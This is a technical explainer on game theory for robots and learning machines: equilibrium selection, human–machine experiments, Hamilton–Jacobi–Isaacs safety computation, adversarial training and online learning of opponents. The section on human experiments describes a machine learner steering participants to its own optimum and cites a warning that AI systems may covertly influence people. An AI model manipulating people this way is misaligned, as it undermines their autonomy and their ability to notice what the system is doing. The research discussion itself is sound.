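The cart game has exactly one feedback Nash equilibrium, but it can have three if the cart sits on top of a hill and tends to roll away. With dx/dt = 2x + u1 + u2 and the same costs as before, both robots can use a gain of 1.549, or either robot can use 3.732 while the other uses 0.268. Starting from x = 1, each robot's cost again equals its own gain, so each prefers the equilibrium in which the other uses the larger gain.

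If both act on that preference, their gains add up to 0.536. The total must exceed 2 to hold the cart, so the cart rolls away. It also rolls away if one robot uses the even-handed 1.549 and the other uses 0.268. Each robot follows a correct Nash policy, but the two policies come from different equilibria. Zero-sum games don't have this problem, because saddle-point policies are interchangeable.

*ALGAMES* (2021), which presents a program for solving games with constraints, explains that a unique Nash equilibrium coordinates the players without any communication, but when there are several equilibria, each player has to decide alone which to follow. Roboticists have met this problem in automated driving. When two cars merge, there may be one equilibrium in which the first car goes ahead and another in which the second does, and the cars collide if each follows the equilibrium in which it goes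 first.

The maximum number of equilibria grows quickly with the number of players. *The solution set of the N-player scalar feedback Nash algebraic Riccati equations* (Engwerda) shows that N players can have up to 2^N − 1 equilibria when the state has a single component, which is three for two players and 1,023 for ten. *Nash equilibria in scalar discrete-time linear quadratic games* (2024) establishes the same limit of three for two players in discrete time. With more components there may be no limit. *On finite-horizon approximation of an infinite-horizon feedback Nash equilibrium* (2025) constructs a four-player game with three state components that has infinitely many equilibria.

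Most software stops at the first equilibrium it finds. Cavalagli, Bemporad and Zanon (2026), in *Characterization and Computation of Feedback Nash Equilibria*, give a method that finds all of them for single-component games in discrete time, including games in which players discount the future. Discounting multiplies the cost at each successive step by another factor of γ, a number below 1, as reinforcement learning usually does. The total discounted cost can therefore be finite even though the state grows forever. At γ = 0.9, for example, the state can grow by 5 percent at every step and the total stays finite. A set of policies can thus meet every condition for a Nash equilibrium and still fail to stabilise the system. Cavalagli and colleagues also give a condition that rules this out, which at γ = 0.9 is that some player's weight on the squared state exceeds about 0.3 percent of its weight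 on squared effort.

Fixing an end time is one way to get a single answer. *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games* (2025) states that this requires the players' equations, solved backwards from the end, to have exactly one solution at every step. But the answer can depend on small details of how the game ends. Suppose each robot in the hilltop game also has a penalty on the cart's final position. If the penalties are equal, both robots get the same gain. If one robot's penalty is even slightly larger, then over a long enough horizon that robot ends up with the gain of 3.732 and does nearly all the work. Two designers who chose slightly different penalties could therefore compute incompatible policies. Traffic rules and turn signals are more dependable because everyone can see them. A controller can also try to infer from the other player's behaviour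 which equilibrium that player expects, which is part of the problem of learning an unknown opponent.

### Leaders, followers and conjectures

The remaining concepts describe players who anticipate each other's reactions. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, designed a game in which each concept predicts a different outcome. A person chooses a number h and a machine chooses a number m. Their costs are

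cH = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

cM = m²/2 + h² − hm

The person would most like h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, and the machine would most like both numbers to be 0. Putting each predicted outcome into the formulas gives these costs:

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg, person leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
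| Consistent conjectural variations | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Reverse Stackelberg, machine leads | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to an action and a follower then chooses its best reply. The leader anticipates this reply and picks the action that is best for itself. In this game the machine's best reply is always m = h. A person who knows this chooses h = 0.2, which nearly halves their cost compared with the Nash equilibrium.

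The leader's advantage depends entirely on the follower replying as expected. If the machine stays at −0.2 instead, a person who has committed to 0.2 has a loss of 0.224, compared with 0.144 in the Nash outcome. Zero-sum games are the exception, because the follower's best reply is also the worst one for the leader, so a leader who has prepared for it can only gain if the follower does something else.

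In a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a rule for responding to the follower, as when a road authority announces a toll that rises with traffic. The leader chooses the rule that gives it the best outcome, given that the follower will minimize its own cost under that rule. Here the machine can announce m = 5h/11. The two terms in the person's cost that would move h away from zero, 2h/15 and −22m/75, then cancel. The person's best choice is therefore h = 0, which gives the machine its ideal outcome.

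This also fails against a follower who doesn't respond to incentives. If the person plays 0.2 anyway, the rule requires the machine to play 0.09, at a cost of 0.026, although playing 0.2 would reduce its cost to 0.020. The machine therefore has an incentive to break the rule, and a follower who expects it to do so has no reason to respect the rule.

A consistent conjectural variations equilibrium has no fixed leader. Each player holds a conjecture, a belief about how the other will react when it changes its own action. The players are in equilibrium when each policy is the best one given that player's conjecture, and each conjecture matches how the other actually reacts. Here the machine raises m by about 1.35 for each unit the person raises h, the person lowers h by about 0.54 for each unit the machine raises m, and each expects the other to react this way. If one player changes how it reacts,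 the other is optimising against a false belief, and its loss has no upper limit.

### How people played against learning machines

Chasnov and colleagues then had people play this game in three experiments, each with a different group of 20 people recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies. Participants moved a cursor left or right to set h. The height of a rectangle on the screen showed their current cost, and they were told to keep it as small as possible. They did not see the machine's number. The three experiments differed only in how the machine learned.

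In the first experiment, the machine used gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting m in whichever direction lowered its own cost. Each person played two 40-second trials at each of seven adjustment speeds. The slowest speed was zero, so the machine stayed at −0.2, its half of the Nash equilibrium. People found the best reply to that and so ended near the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest speed, the machine copied h almost at once, so people were in effect choosing for both players. They found the choice that suited them and ended near the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader.

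In the second experiment, the machine estimated how people reacted to it by playing pairs of trials with slightly different policies and measuring how much the person's action changed. It then switched to the policy that was best given that estimate. Over ten rounds, play moved from the Stackelberg outcome towards the consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, which favoured the person. The change was statistically significant in the players' policies but not in their actions. In theory, modelling its opponent roughly doubles the machine's cost, from 0.020 to 0.043.

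The third machine also varied its policy between paired trials, but it only compared its own costs under the two versions and moved further towards the one with the lower cost. After ten rounds, the participants' actions had shifted close to (0, 0), which is the machine's own optimum and the reverse Stackelberg outcome. The final policies still differed measurably from the predicted ones, but the machine's final costs did not differ significantly from the lowest possible. The machine was not given the participants' cost function. It influenced their actions by changing which action was best for them, and they kept choosing that action.

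The same task with the same costs thus led to different equilibria depending on how the machine learned. An engineer who picks a learning rule for a system that interacts with people therefore also picks an equilibrium, perhaps without knowing it. In the doctoral thesis *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality*, Chasnov (2024) warns that capable AI systems may discover ways to pursue their own objectives by influencing people without those people noticing.

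Other evidence supports parts of this account. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009), pairs of people played physical versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game, and mostly reached Nash equilibria. When one person played both sides, one with each hand, the outcome was cooperative. In a University of Washington research poster, Isa (2024) reports simulations in which the person controlled 64 numbers and the machine 128. Faster adaptation again moved play from the Nash to the Stackelberg equilibrium.

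The human participants in the experiments controlled a single number in short trials, with a goal that the researchers set and displayed on screen. The results are good evidence that people respond sensibly to a clear incentive, even when they can't see what the machine is doing. They are much weaker evidence about how users with private goals would behave, and almost no evidence about users who would accept a worse score to make the machine fail.

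## Computing a safe policy against the worst case

The zero-sum safety game is the relevant model when an opponent would accept a worse score to make the machine fail. Its safety value is defined over every policy and every future moment, so it cannot be computed directly from the definition. Dynamic programming replaces the definition with a condition on one step at a time.

### The Isaacs equation

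Write m(x) for the safety margin in state x. If only the present moment counts, the controller can guarantee exactly m(x), so V0(x) = m(x). Now add one step. The controller picks u, the opponent sees it and picks d, and the state moves to f(x, u, d). Nobody can change the current margin any more, so the smallest margin over the two moments is

V1(x) = min{ m(x), max over u, min over d, of V0(f(x, u, d)) }

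Putting V1 in place of V0 on the right gives V2, and so on. Each extra step gives the opponent one more chance, so the numbers can only fall or stay the same. Once they stop changing, they satisfy the discrete-time Isaacs equation:

V(x) = min{ m(x), max over u, min over d, of V(f(x, u, d)) }

The current value is the smaller of the current margin and the best next value that the controller can guarantee against the worst reply. The equation takes a minimum over time, rather than the sum used in most control problems, because in a sum ten seconds of wide clearance could offset a brief collision.

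The policy also comes from the equation, and is to choose the u that attains the maximum. If V(x) is nonnegative, the current margin is too, and this u leads to a state whose value is also nonnegative, whatever the opponent does within the action bound. The same argument applies at every later state, so the margin never becomes negative.

### The equation in continuous time

When time runs continuously, the condition becomes a differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, give a tutorial on it. For safety at every moment it reads

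∂V/∂t + min{ 0, max over u, min over d, of p·f(x, u, d) } = 0, with V(x, 0) = m(x)

Time t runs from −T to 0, where T is the length of the period to survive. The condition V(x, 0) = m(x) covers the case with no time left. As in Isaacs's condition, p is the gradient of V, so p·f is the rate at which the value changes. The controller tries to raise that rate, and the opponent, choosing second, tries to lower it. Because of the minimum with zero, a longer period lowers the guaranteed margin only when the value falls even under the controller's best action. If the controller can make the value rise, a longer period makes no difference, because the low point is already in the past.

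Without that minimum, the equation finds the states from which the opponent can force a failure at exactly the final moment. A car that hits a pedestrian and drives on has left the failure set by then, so it would count as safe. Solvers prevent this by keeping the smaller of the old and new values at every step.

Because the opponent moves second, the calculation does not rely on Isaacs's condition. Bansal and colleagues point out that this order makes sense even for something like wind. A gust does not react to the controls, but one of the possible gusts is the worst for the chosen action.

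### Following another car

In the earlier example of two cars, the follower can brake at up to 6 metres per second squared and the leader at up to 8. Both now travel at 20 metres per second. The state consists of the gap s, the follower's speed v and the leader's speed w, and the margin is the gap.

If both brake as hard as they can, the leader stops after 20²/16 = 25 metres and the follower after 20²/12 = 33.3 metres. The follower therefore needs a gap of 8.3 metres. For other speeds, as long as the closest approach is still to come, the value is

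V = s + w²/16 − v²/12

The Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation confirms this. The gap changes at the rate w − v, and braking at u and d lowers the two speeds, so

p·f = (w − v) + (v/6)u − (w/8)d

The follower's best choice is u = 6, which adds v. The leader's most harmful choice is d = 8, which subtracts w. The total is zero, so the value stays constant when both sides do their best. It falls if the follower brakes late and rises if the leader brakes gently.

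Suppose the leader can actually brake at 10 m/s². The same expression gives −w/4, so the value falls by a quarter of a metre for every metre the leader travels. The leader travels 20 metres before it stops, so the value falls by 5 metres in total, and the gap should have been 13.3 metres.

| Leader's hardest braking | Gap needed | Impact speed if the follower kept 8.3 m | Cars per lane per hour at the needed gap |
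|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 8.3 m | No impact | 5,400 |
| 10 m/s² | 13.3 m | 7.7 m/s | 3,900 |
| Stops dead | 33.3 m | 17.3 m/s | 1,900 |

A car using the bound of 8 therefore hits the leader at 28 kilometres per hour, even though it braked perfectly from the first instant and its computed value was zero, which counts as safe. The last column, which assumes cars 5 metres long, shows why a designer can't just choose the widest bound. All these figures ignore reaction time. A delay of half a second adds 10 metres to each gap, which is more than the first gap itself.

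### Why grid solvers stop at five or six dimensions

Few problems have a formula like this one. The standard method lays a grid over the state space, stores a value at every point, and applies the equation repeatedly until it covers the whole period. As the grid gets finer, the error shrinks towards zero.

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (*ISAACS*, 2022) solved the safety game for a small race car whose state has five numbers (two for position and one each for speed, heading and steering angle). Their table held about 91 million values, or about 39 points per dimension, and took up 0.7 gigabytes. At the same resolution, a sixth number would bring the table to 28 gigabytes and a seventh to 1.1 terabytes. A walking robot with 36 numbers would need about 10^57 values, more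 than there are atoms in the Earth. Using a finer grid also adds a lot of computation. In six dimensions, halving the spacing multiplies the number of points by 64 and requires time steps half as long, so the solver does 128 times as much work.

Faster hardware raises the limit only slightly. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) solved a four-dimensional pursuit game with 31 points per dimension in 16 milliseconds on one workstation graphics card. At the same speed per point, six dimensions would take about 15 seconds. Eight dimensions, enough to model two cars, would take four hours and more than three terabytes of memory. These times are optimistic because each added dimension also increases the computation per point.

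For small problems, a fast solver can recompute the policy while the robot is operating. Engineers used to spend minutes or hours computing a table once, and the robot then looked values up in it. That table becomes wrong as soon as the wind, the dynamics or the action bound changes. With a fast solver, a car that detects that the vehicle ahead is a sports car could replace the 8.3-metre rule with the 13.3-metre rule at once, but it would still be in danger if it were already closer than 13.3 metres.

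Some methods keep a guarantee without using the full grid. Bansal and colleagues describe systems that split into parts small enough to solve separately, and faster formulas for linear dynamics. Weekly and Bayen mention newer methods that replace curved dynamics with a linear approximation and treat the approximation error as another adversary, which gives a valid but more conservative guarantee. All of these methods need the system to have a helpful structure.

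### Learning the value from samples

A neural network can replace the table. A program simulates many runs instead of visiting every state, and repeatedly moves the network's estimate for each visited state closer to the right-hand side of the Isaacs equation.

The plain equation is unsuitable for this because it has too many solutions. Suppose the margin is never below −10 and the program starts with V = −1,000 everywhere. The right-hand side is then min{ m(x), −1,000 }, which is again −1,000, so the wrong guess satisfies the equation and the program never changes it. The grid method avoids this by starting from V = m and lowering the values from there.

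In 2019 Fisac and other colleagues introduced a discounted version for a single controller, and Hsu and colleagues extended it to two players. Leaving aside the random choices used in training, it reads

V(x) = (1 − γ) m(x) + γ min{ m(x), max over u, min over d, of V(f(x, u, d)) }

Here γ is slightly below 1, and *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets it as the probability that the episode continues after each step. Suppose two guesses differ by at most D at any state. Taking maxima and minima can't enlarge that difference, and multiplying by γ shrinks it, so after one update they differ by at most γD. The update is therefore a contraction, so it has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach that solution from any starting guess. With γ = 0.99, about 460 updates over all states reduce the error by a factor of 100. This argument assumes exact updates at every state, so it does not fully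 apply to a neural network, which changes its estimates at many states whenever it learns from one.

Discounting also biases the value upward. The current margin is never below the true value, so mixing it in can't lower the result. Suppose a state has a margin of 1, and k steps later the margin will unavoidably drop to −1 and stay there. The true value is −1. The discounted value is 1 − 2γ^k, which at γ = 0.99 is positive whenever the failure is 69 or more steps away. With steps of a tenth of a second, a car that can't avoid crashing looks safe until about seven seconds before the crash. The error vanishes as γ approaches 1, but learning then slows down. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) develops a different discounted equation that is meant to preserve what the value says about safety.

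### Training against a learned adversary

Simulation also needs an opponent, and nobody knows the worst one in advance. ISAACS, a method from Hsu and colleagues, therefore trains three networks together: a critic to estimate the value, a controller to raise it, and an adversary to lower it by disturbing the car's motion within fixed limits.

The controller first learns without disturbances, then the adversary learns to attack that fixed controller, and then the two train together. The adversary updates more often than the controller, which preserves the adversary's advantage of moving second. The program also keeps a leaderboard of past controllers and adversaries and draws opponents from it, favouring those that win most. This helps prevent the controller from overfitting to its latest opponent.

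The race car model has only five dimensions, so the result can be compared with the exact grid solution. The controller was much more robust than one trained against random disturbances, which prepare a car for average conditions. When trained against the strongest disturbances, it was nearly as robust as the exact solution. The critic used less than a thousandth as many numbers as the grid. Its false-safe rate was 1.4 percent and its false-unsafe rate was 20.4 percent.

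Against the true worst-case disturbance, however, the learned controller failed from 10.4 percent of the states that are in fact safe. Twelve percent of the states where the controller fails in the true worst case looked safe when it was tested against the learned adversary instead.

Let J(π, δ) be the smallest margin reached when controller π plays adversary δ. The margin π can guarantee is the minimum of J(π, δ) over all allowed adversaries. A weak controller lowers this minimum, which makes the system more cautious than necessary, while a weak adversary fails to find the minimum, so the estimated guarantee is too high. A value learned from play between the two is therefore an estimate that can be too low or too high.

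In the car-following example, suppose the designer's braking bound of 8 is correct this time, but training never finds a leader that brakes harder than 7. A gap of 4.8 metres would then seem to be enough. If a real leader brakes at 8, the follower hits it after 2.2 seconds at a relative speed of 4.4 metres per second.

In principle, an engineer can verify a learned value function by checking that it doesn't exceed the right-hand side of the undiscounted Isaacs equation at any state. If it passes, every state where it is non-negative is safe. But the check requires finding the true worst action at every state, which brings back the problem that made the grid too large. Hsu and colleagues instead check all allowed disturbances around a single planned path while the car drives. Their method is a kind of safety filter.

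### Making the training settle

Two networks that learn against each other may never settle. Suppose the controller chooses a number u to raise, and the adversary a number d to lower, the payoff

J = u²/2 + 2ud + d²/2

The adversary's best reply is d = −2u, which leaves the controller with −1.5u². The controller should therefore choose 0, and so should the adversary. If both instead adjust their numbers continuously at the same rate, they circle this point, and if they adjust in steps of any finite size, they spiral away from it. If the adversary learns twice as fast and the steps are small, they spiral in towards it.

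In *MAGICS*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) build a training method on this effect. Their adversary learns faster than the controller, and their critic accounts for how both will respond when its estimates change. They prove that training converges to an equilibrium if the networks start close enough to it, the functions are smooth, the sampling noise averages out to zero, the learning rates shrink at suitable speeds, and the adversary learns faster than the controller by more than some threshold.

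The last condition is hard to use because nobody knows where the equilibrium is or how close is close enough. The equilibrium is also only local, so small changes to the adversary's network don't produce a stronger attack, but a completely different attack might be stronger. The theorem explains why training should stop oscillating, but it doesn't make the learned value a bound.

Wang and colleagues' own experiments show how misleading a learned adversary can be. In one, a controller tried to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there while an adversary pushed against it. They trained one pair with the new method and another with a baseline method, then had every controller play every adversary. These are the controllers' win rates for the more advanced of two underlying learning algorithms:

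| Controller | Against the baseline adversary | Against the MAGICS adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80.25% | 61.25% |
| MAGICS | 80.75% | 66.5% |

Someone who tested each controller only against its own training partner would compare 80.25 with 66.5 and choose the baseline, even though the other controller does better against either adversary. The MAGICS adversary isn't reliably stronger, however. With the simpler learning algorithm, the baseline controller won 59.6 percent of games against the MAGICS adversary and 53 percent against its own training partner.

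Wang and colleagues also trained controllers for a four-legged robot with 36 state variables, using simulated tugs of up to 50 newtons. When a person pulled on the real robot, the MAGICS controller kept it standing for 25 seconds, with the force peaking above 120 newtons. Under the ISAACS controller, the robot fell at a lower peak force. This is encouraging evidence that such methods work on systems with far too many state variables for grids. However, it is a single demonstration, the two controllers faced different pulls, and forces above 50 newtons were outside the bound used in training.

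### An adversary inside a learned world model

All the methods so far need a simulator whose state and disturbances have a physical meaning. A robot that slides a fried egg off a spatula works from camera images instead, without equations for how the egg moves. It can use a world model, a neural network that compresses images into an internal state z and predicts how z changes after each action. Bajcsy and Fisac defined their game for chatbots on this kind of state.

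In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) place an adversary inside such a model. The adversary's action is to change the prediction itself. The equation keeps its form:

V(z) = min{ m(z), max over a, min over F, of the expected V(z′) }

Here a is the robot's action, z′ is the next internal state, and F is a set of altered predictions that serves as the action bound of this game. F should be large enough for the adversary to produce the accidents that really happen, but not so large that it can produce implausible ones, such as an egg jumping off a level spatula.

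Seo and Bajcsy limit the adversary in two ways. An altered prediction must stay within a certain statistical distance of the original, and it must lead to internal states that resemble those in the training data. They set both limits using recorded runs that the model was not trained on. They make the distance limit wide enough that, with a chosen probability, every real transition in a new run of the same kind falls within it.

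The first test used a simulated car that moves at constant speed while a disturbance pushes it off course. The car's dynamics are simple enough to compute the true safe set, although the world model receives only images.

| Adversary's limits | Safe states labelled unsafe | Unsafe states labelled safe |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| Half the calibrated distance | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Calibrated | 2.3% | 6.6% |
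| Twice the calibrated distance | 73.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibrated distance, no resemblance check | 75.9% | 0.0% |

A bound that is too large or too small by a factor of two ruins the result. With the calibrated limits, 2.1 percent of test runs failed, compared with 21.8 percent without an adversary. The value still labelled one in fifteen unsafe states as safe.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm slid one block onto another while the block's weight and friction varied. With one of the task policies tested, the arm failed in 54 percent of runs, and a safety filter trained without an adversary did not lower that rate. The filter trained with the calibrated adversary reduced failures to 19 percent and raised successes from 44 to 73 percent. Without the resemblance check, the filter became so cautious that the arm never completed the task.

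On a real robot arm serving fried eggs, the filter cut the failure rate from 44 to 13 percent. In a separate test, the robot used the adversary's predictions to choose among eight candidate motions, and its success rate rose from 7 of 20 trials to 14 of 20. The sample is small, but the improvement is large and agrees with the simulations.

Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that their training may not reach a true saddle point, so the adversary may miss bad outcomes within its limits. The adversary also can't produce an outcome that the world model never learned to predict. The calibration also assumes that new runs resemble the recorded ones. That assumption is reasonable for friction, which does not depend on how the filter works, but poor for a hostile person, who can study the filter and do something that appears in none of the recordings.

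## Learning the opponent's strategy during operation

Recorded data can narrow the range of behavior a controller must expect from its opponent before the system starts operating. The controller can also narrow that range during operation by observing the opponent. This lets it become less cautious, but it still needs a way to stay safe against any behavior the evidence has not yet ruled out.

### Keeping every strategy that fits the data

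Bianchin, Lefringhausen and colleagues (2025), in *A Set-Theoretic Robust Control Approach for Linear Quadratic Games with Unknown Counterparts*, do this for games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Their controller knows how the machine moves and how its own action affects it. It does not know the opponent's costs, the opponent's policy, or how strongly the opponent's actions move the machine. Many learning methods replace these unknowns with a single best estimate. Bianchin and colleagues instead use a set-membership method, which keeps every opponent strategy that could have produced the data. They write the dynamics as

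dx/dt = Ax + B1u1 − Θx + w

The matrix Θ is the product of the opponent's gains and the strength of its inputs, and the controller only needs this product. The term w contains everything else, including outside disturbances and any departure by the opponent from a fixed policy. The designer must supply a bound on w. The method then runs in a loop:

1. Start with a wide set of strategies that contains the true one, and compute a policy that is stable against all of them.
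2. Run this policy for a short time, recording the state, its rate of change and the controller's own action.
3. For each measurement, discard every Θ that could not have produced it with any allowed w.
4. Compute a new policy that is stable against all the remaining strategies, and return to step 2.

The cart from the earlier examples shows the arithmetic. Suppose the other robot pushes with −θx, where θ is unknown, so that

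dx/dt = u − θx + w, with w at most 0.1 in size

The controller sets u = 0 at x = 1 and measures dx/dt = −0.45. Then θ = 0.45 + w, so θ lies between 0.35 and 0.55.

With u = −kx, the cart returns to its mark if k + θ is positive. In this one-dimensional case, the method picks the gain that is best against the least helpful strategy left in the set, θmin. With the same cost as before, x² + u², that gain is

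k = √(1 + θmin²) − θmin

If the designer initially allows any θ from −1 to 2, the first gain is 2.41, and it falls to 0.71 after one measurement. If the true θ is 0.5, the ideal gain is 0.62, so a single good measurement removes most of the extra gain added for caution.

### One certificate for the whole set

When the state has several components, Θ is a matrix. Each measurement cuts flat slices off the set of possible matrices, which leaves a solid with flat faces and corners. The set still contains infinitely many strategies, but the controller only has to check the corners. It looks for a gain K1 and a single positive definite matrix W that satisfy, for the Θ at every corner,

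(A − Θ − B1K1)W + W(A − Θ − B1K1)ᵀ + I ≤ 0

For matrices, "≤ 0" means the left-hand side has no positive eigenvalue. The condition guarantees that xᵀW⁻¹x, a measure of distance from the target, shrinks along every path when w is zero, so W is a certificate of stability. Substituting Y for K1W makes the condition linear in the unknowns, so a standard solver can find the policy that minimizes the objective among those that satisfy the condition.

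Any strategy inside the set is a weighted average of the corners. The left-hand side depends linearly on Θ, so averaging the corner inequalities with the same weights gives the inequality for that strategy. This works only because all the corners share one W. Suppose two corners lead to these closed-loop matrices, written row by row:

[−1, 10; 0, −1] and [−1, 0; 10, −1]

Each is stable because both of its eigenvalues are −1. Their average, [−1, 5; 5, −1], has an eigenvalue of 4, so the state grows as e^(4t). A designer who checked each corner with its own certificate would approve a controller that fails against an opponent halfway between the corners.

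With a shared certificate, the same measure of distance also keeps shrinking even if the opponent moves around within the set during operation. But a shared certificate may not exist when the set is very wide, so the loop can fail at its first step. The theorem's corner condition, as printed, omits the term I. Without that term, the solver can scale W and the cost down towards zero together, and the problem has no minimum.

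### The simulated robot and human

Bianchin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that helps a person move its arm to a target, as in rehabilitation or heavy lifting. The robot sampled every 0.01 seconds and updated its policy every 0.03 seconds. It did not know the person's costs or how strongly the person's input moved the arm. The simulated person followed an equilibrium policy plus an oscillating push that faded over time, to represent someone settling into the task.

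The robot's position and velocity gains settled at 14.10 and 12.52, which are 2 and 4 percent higher than the Nash gains of 13.81 and 12.05. They did not reach the Nash values because some uncertainty about the person remained.

A second test stopped the learning after six samples and compared two controllers. The robust controller was computed from the whole set of strategies that the samples had not ruled out, and the other from the average estimate. Each ran against the four most extreme strategies in that set (its corners). The robust controller was stable against all four, while the average-estimate controller went unstable against one. The test shows that the average-estimate controller was taking a risk that the data did not justify. It does not show how often such a risk leads to failure, because the simulated person was not one of the four opponents.

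The paper describes feedback policies but prints the Riccati equation for open-loop plans. For the two robots pushing a cart, this equation gives a gain of 0.707, while the feedback equilibrium has a gain of 0.577. The learning loop never uses the equation, so the stability guarantee is unaffected, but an engineer who used it to check a learned policy would be comparing the policy with the wrong equilibrium. The position gains the paper reports for both players satisfy the feedback equations if the person's input has a scaling factor of 0.8. The paper prints 0.5, but its figures for the person's combined effect imply 0.8.

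The more serious limitation is the bound on w, because it also limits how much the opponent may adapt. With the cart at x = 1, an opponent who lowers its gain from 0.5 to 0.3 changes its push by 0.2, twice what the bound allows. At x = 0.1, the same change in gain alters the push by only 0.02. A designer therefore can't tell whether the bound allows a given amount of adaptation without knowing how large the state will get.

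If the opponent exceeds the bound, the method may discard the strategy the opponent is using. Sometimes later measurements contradict earlier ones and leave the set of possible strategies empty, which reveals the problem. But the set can also remain non-empty while excluding the true strategy. For example, if the controller has settled on k = 0.71 and the opponent then switches to θ = −1, the cart rolls away because k + θ becomes −0.29. A hostile opponent could cause this deliberately.

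### How good control starves the learner

Suppose the controller had taken its measurement at x = 0.1 instead of x = 1. With u = 0 again, it measures dx/dt = −0.05. Then θ = 0.5 + 10w, which can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.5. The same disturbance leaves an interval ten times as wide because the opponent's push is proportional to x and is now smaller relative to w. In general, one measurement leaves an interval of width 0.2/|x|.

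A controller that works well therefore loses its source of information. With k = 0.71 and a true θ of 0.5, the cart moves from x = 1 to x = 0.1 in 1.9 seconds if there are no disturbances. Measurements after that are of little use for learning about the opponent, who may be changing at that point.

Learning theorems usually exclude this problem by assuming persistent excitation, the condition that the data keep varying enough to identify the unknowns. *Strategic learning for disturbance rejection in multi-agent systems* (2025) writes it in a typical form. If v is the vector of measured quantities that the learner uses, then over every stretch of T steps

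Σ v vᵀ ≥ βI, for some fixed β > 0

For a single unknown θ, this means the sum of x² over each stretch must stay above β. A measurement at x = 0.1 adds a hundredth as much to the sum as one at x = 1.

When several parameters are unknown, the data must also vary in several directions, and feedback prevents that too. Suppose the controller also doesn't know the strength b of its own push, and dx/dt = bu − θx, ignoring disturbances. With u = −0.7x, the cart's speed is −(0.7b + θ)x. If the controller observes −1.2x, then b = 1 with θ = 0.5 and b = 2 with θ = −0.2 both fit perfectly. More data from the same policy can't distinguish them, because the action is always the same multiple of the state. The usual remedy is to add small random pushes, called probing noise, which keep the data informative but make the control slightly worse.

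The method of Bianchin and colleagues does not need persistent excitation for stability. With the poor measurement at x = 0.1, the controller uses a gain of 1.62 instead of 0.71, which is wasteful but safe for every θ in the interval. A measurement at x = 0.05 might only narrow θ to between −1.5 and 2.5. A best-estimate controller would take the midpoint, 0.5, and use a gain of 0.62, with no allowance for the wider interval. The cart would then roll away for any θ below −0.62. The robust gain for that interval is 3.30.

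The paper's other theorem, on convergence to an ε-Nash strategy, requires persistent excitation. The theorem shows that if the opponent plays its equilibrium policy, the controller's cost under the learned policy is eventually at most ε higher than under any alternative. It does not rule out that the opponent could gain by deviating. Because ε depends on the bound on w, the learned policy may never get close to the ideal one if the designer sets an overly wide bound for safety.

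Another remedy is to keep using old data. *Concurrent learning-based online approximate feedback-Nash equilibrium solution ...* (2013) finds approximate equilibrium policies without requiring persistent excitation. In concurrent learning, the controller stores informative measurements and keeps learning from them alongside new ones, so one good sample at x = 1 stays useful after the cart has come to rest. But a stored sample becomes misleading if the opponent has changed since it was recorded.

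### Learning an equilibrium from running costs

The older approach to learning in differential games is adaptive dynamic programming. In *Multi-player non-zero-sum games* (Vamvoudakis and Lewis, 2011), each player has two small neural networks, a critic that estimates the future cost of the current policies and an actor that stores the player's own policy. Both networks change continuously while the system runs, so nobody has to solve the game's coupled equations in advance.

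The method builds on policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating the current policies and improving them. In the cart game with two robots that use the same gain k, each robot's future cost from position x is Xx², where

X = (1 + k²)/(4k)

The improvement step sets the new gain equal to X. Starting from k = 1, the next gains are 0.5, 0.625, 0.556 and 0.589, which approach the Nash gain of 0.577. A critic can estimate X from data because a robot's cost over a short interval must equal X times the drop in x². When the cart is nearly at rest, the cost and the drop in x² are both close to zero and their ratio is mostly noise, so the method needs persistent excitation. In their simulations, Vamvoudakis and Lewis added probing noise that faded as the networks converged.

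They prove that the system stays stable during learning and that the policies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. But the theorem assumes that the dynamics are known and that every player updates its networks by the same rule. The doctoral thesis *Online Learning Algorithms for Differential Dynamic Games and Optimal Control* (Vamvoudakis, 2011) gives a related result for games on a network, where each player reacts only to its neighbours. A player's policy converges to the best response if its neighbours hold their policies fixed, and the players reach a Nash equilibrium if they all update together. Neither case covers an opponent that changes its policy by a rule of its own.

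Later work in this tradition often proves a weaker result than convergence to the exact answer. In *Strategic learning for disturbance rejection in multi-agent systems*, the network errors are "uniformly ultimately bounded", meaning they eventually enter a limited range and stay there. A designer would still have to check whether a controller with errors of that size is safe.

### Learning the dynamics as well

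*An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Wang, Sun and Malikopoulos, 2026) assumes that neither player knows the dynamics. At each update, its algorithm fits a model to all the data so far and constructs a confidence region that contains the true model with high probability. The game defined by the fitted model may have no stable saddle point, so the algorithm checks for one. It starts from the last model that passed this check and moves towards the new estimate only as far as the check still holds. It then computes both players' policies from the resulting model. It updates again only when a measure of the accumulated information has doubled, so updates become rarer over time.

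The main result is a bound on regret, the total extra cost of learning compared with the value of the game. That value is the average cost both players would reach at the saddle point if they knew the dynamics. With high probability, the regret after T steps grows no faster than √T, so the extra cost per step shrinks towards zero. The largest term in the bound comes from the probing noise that both players add to their actions.

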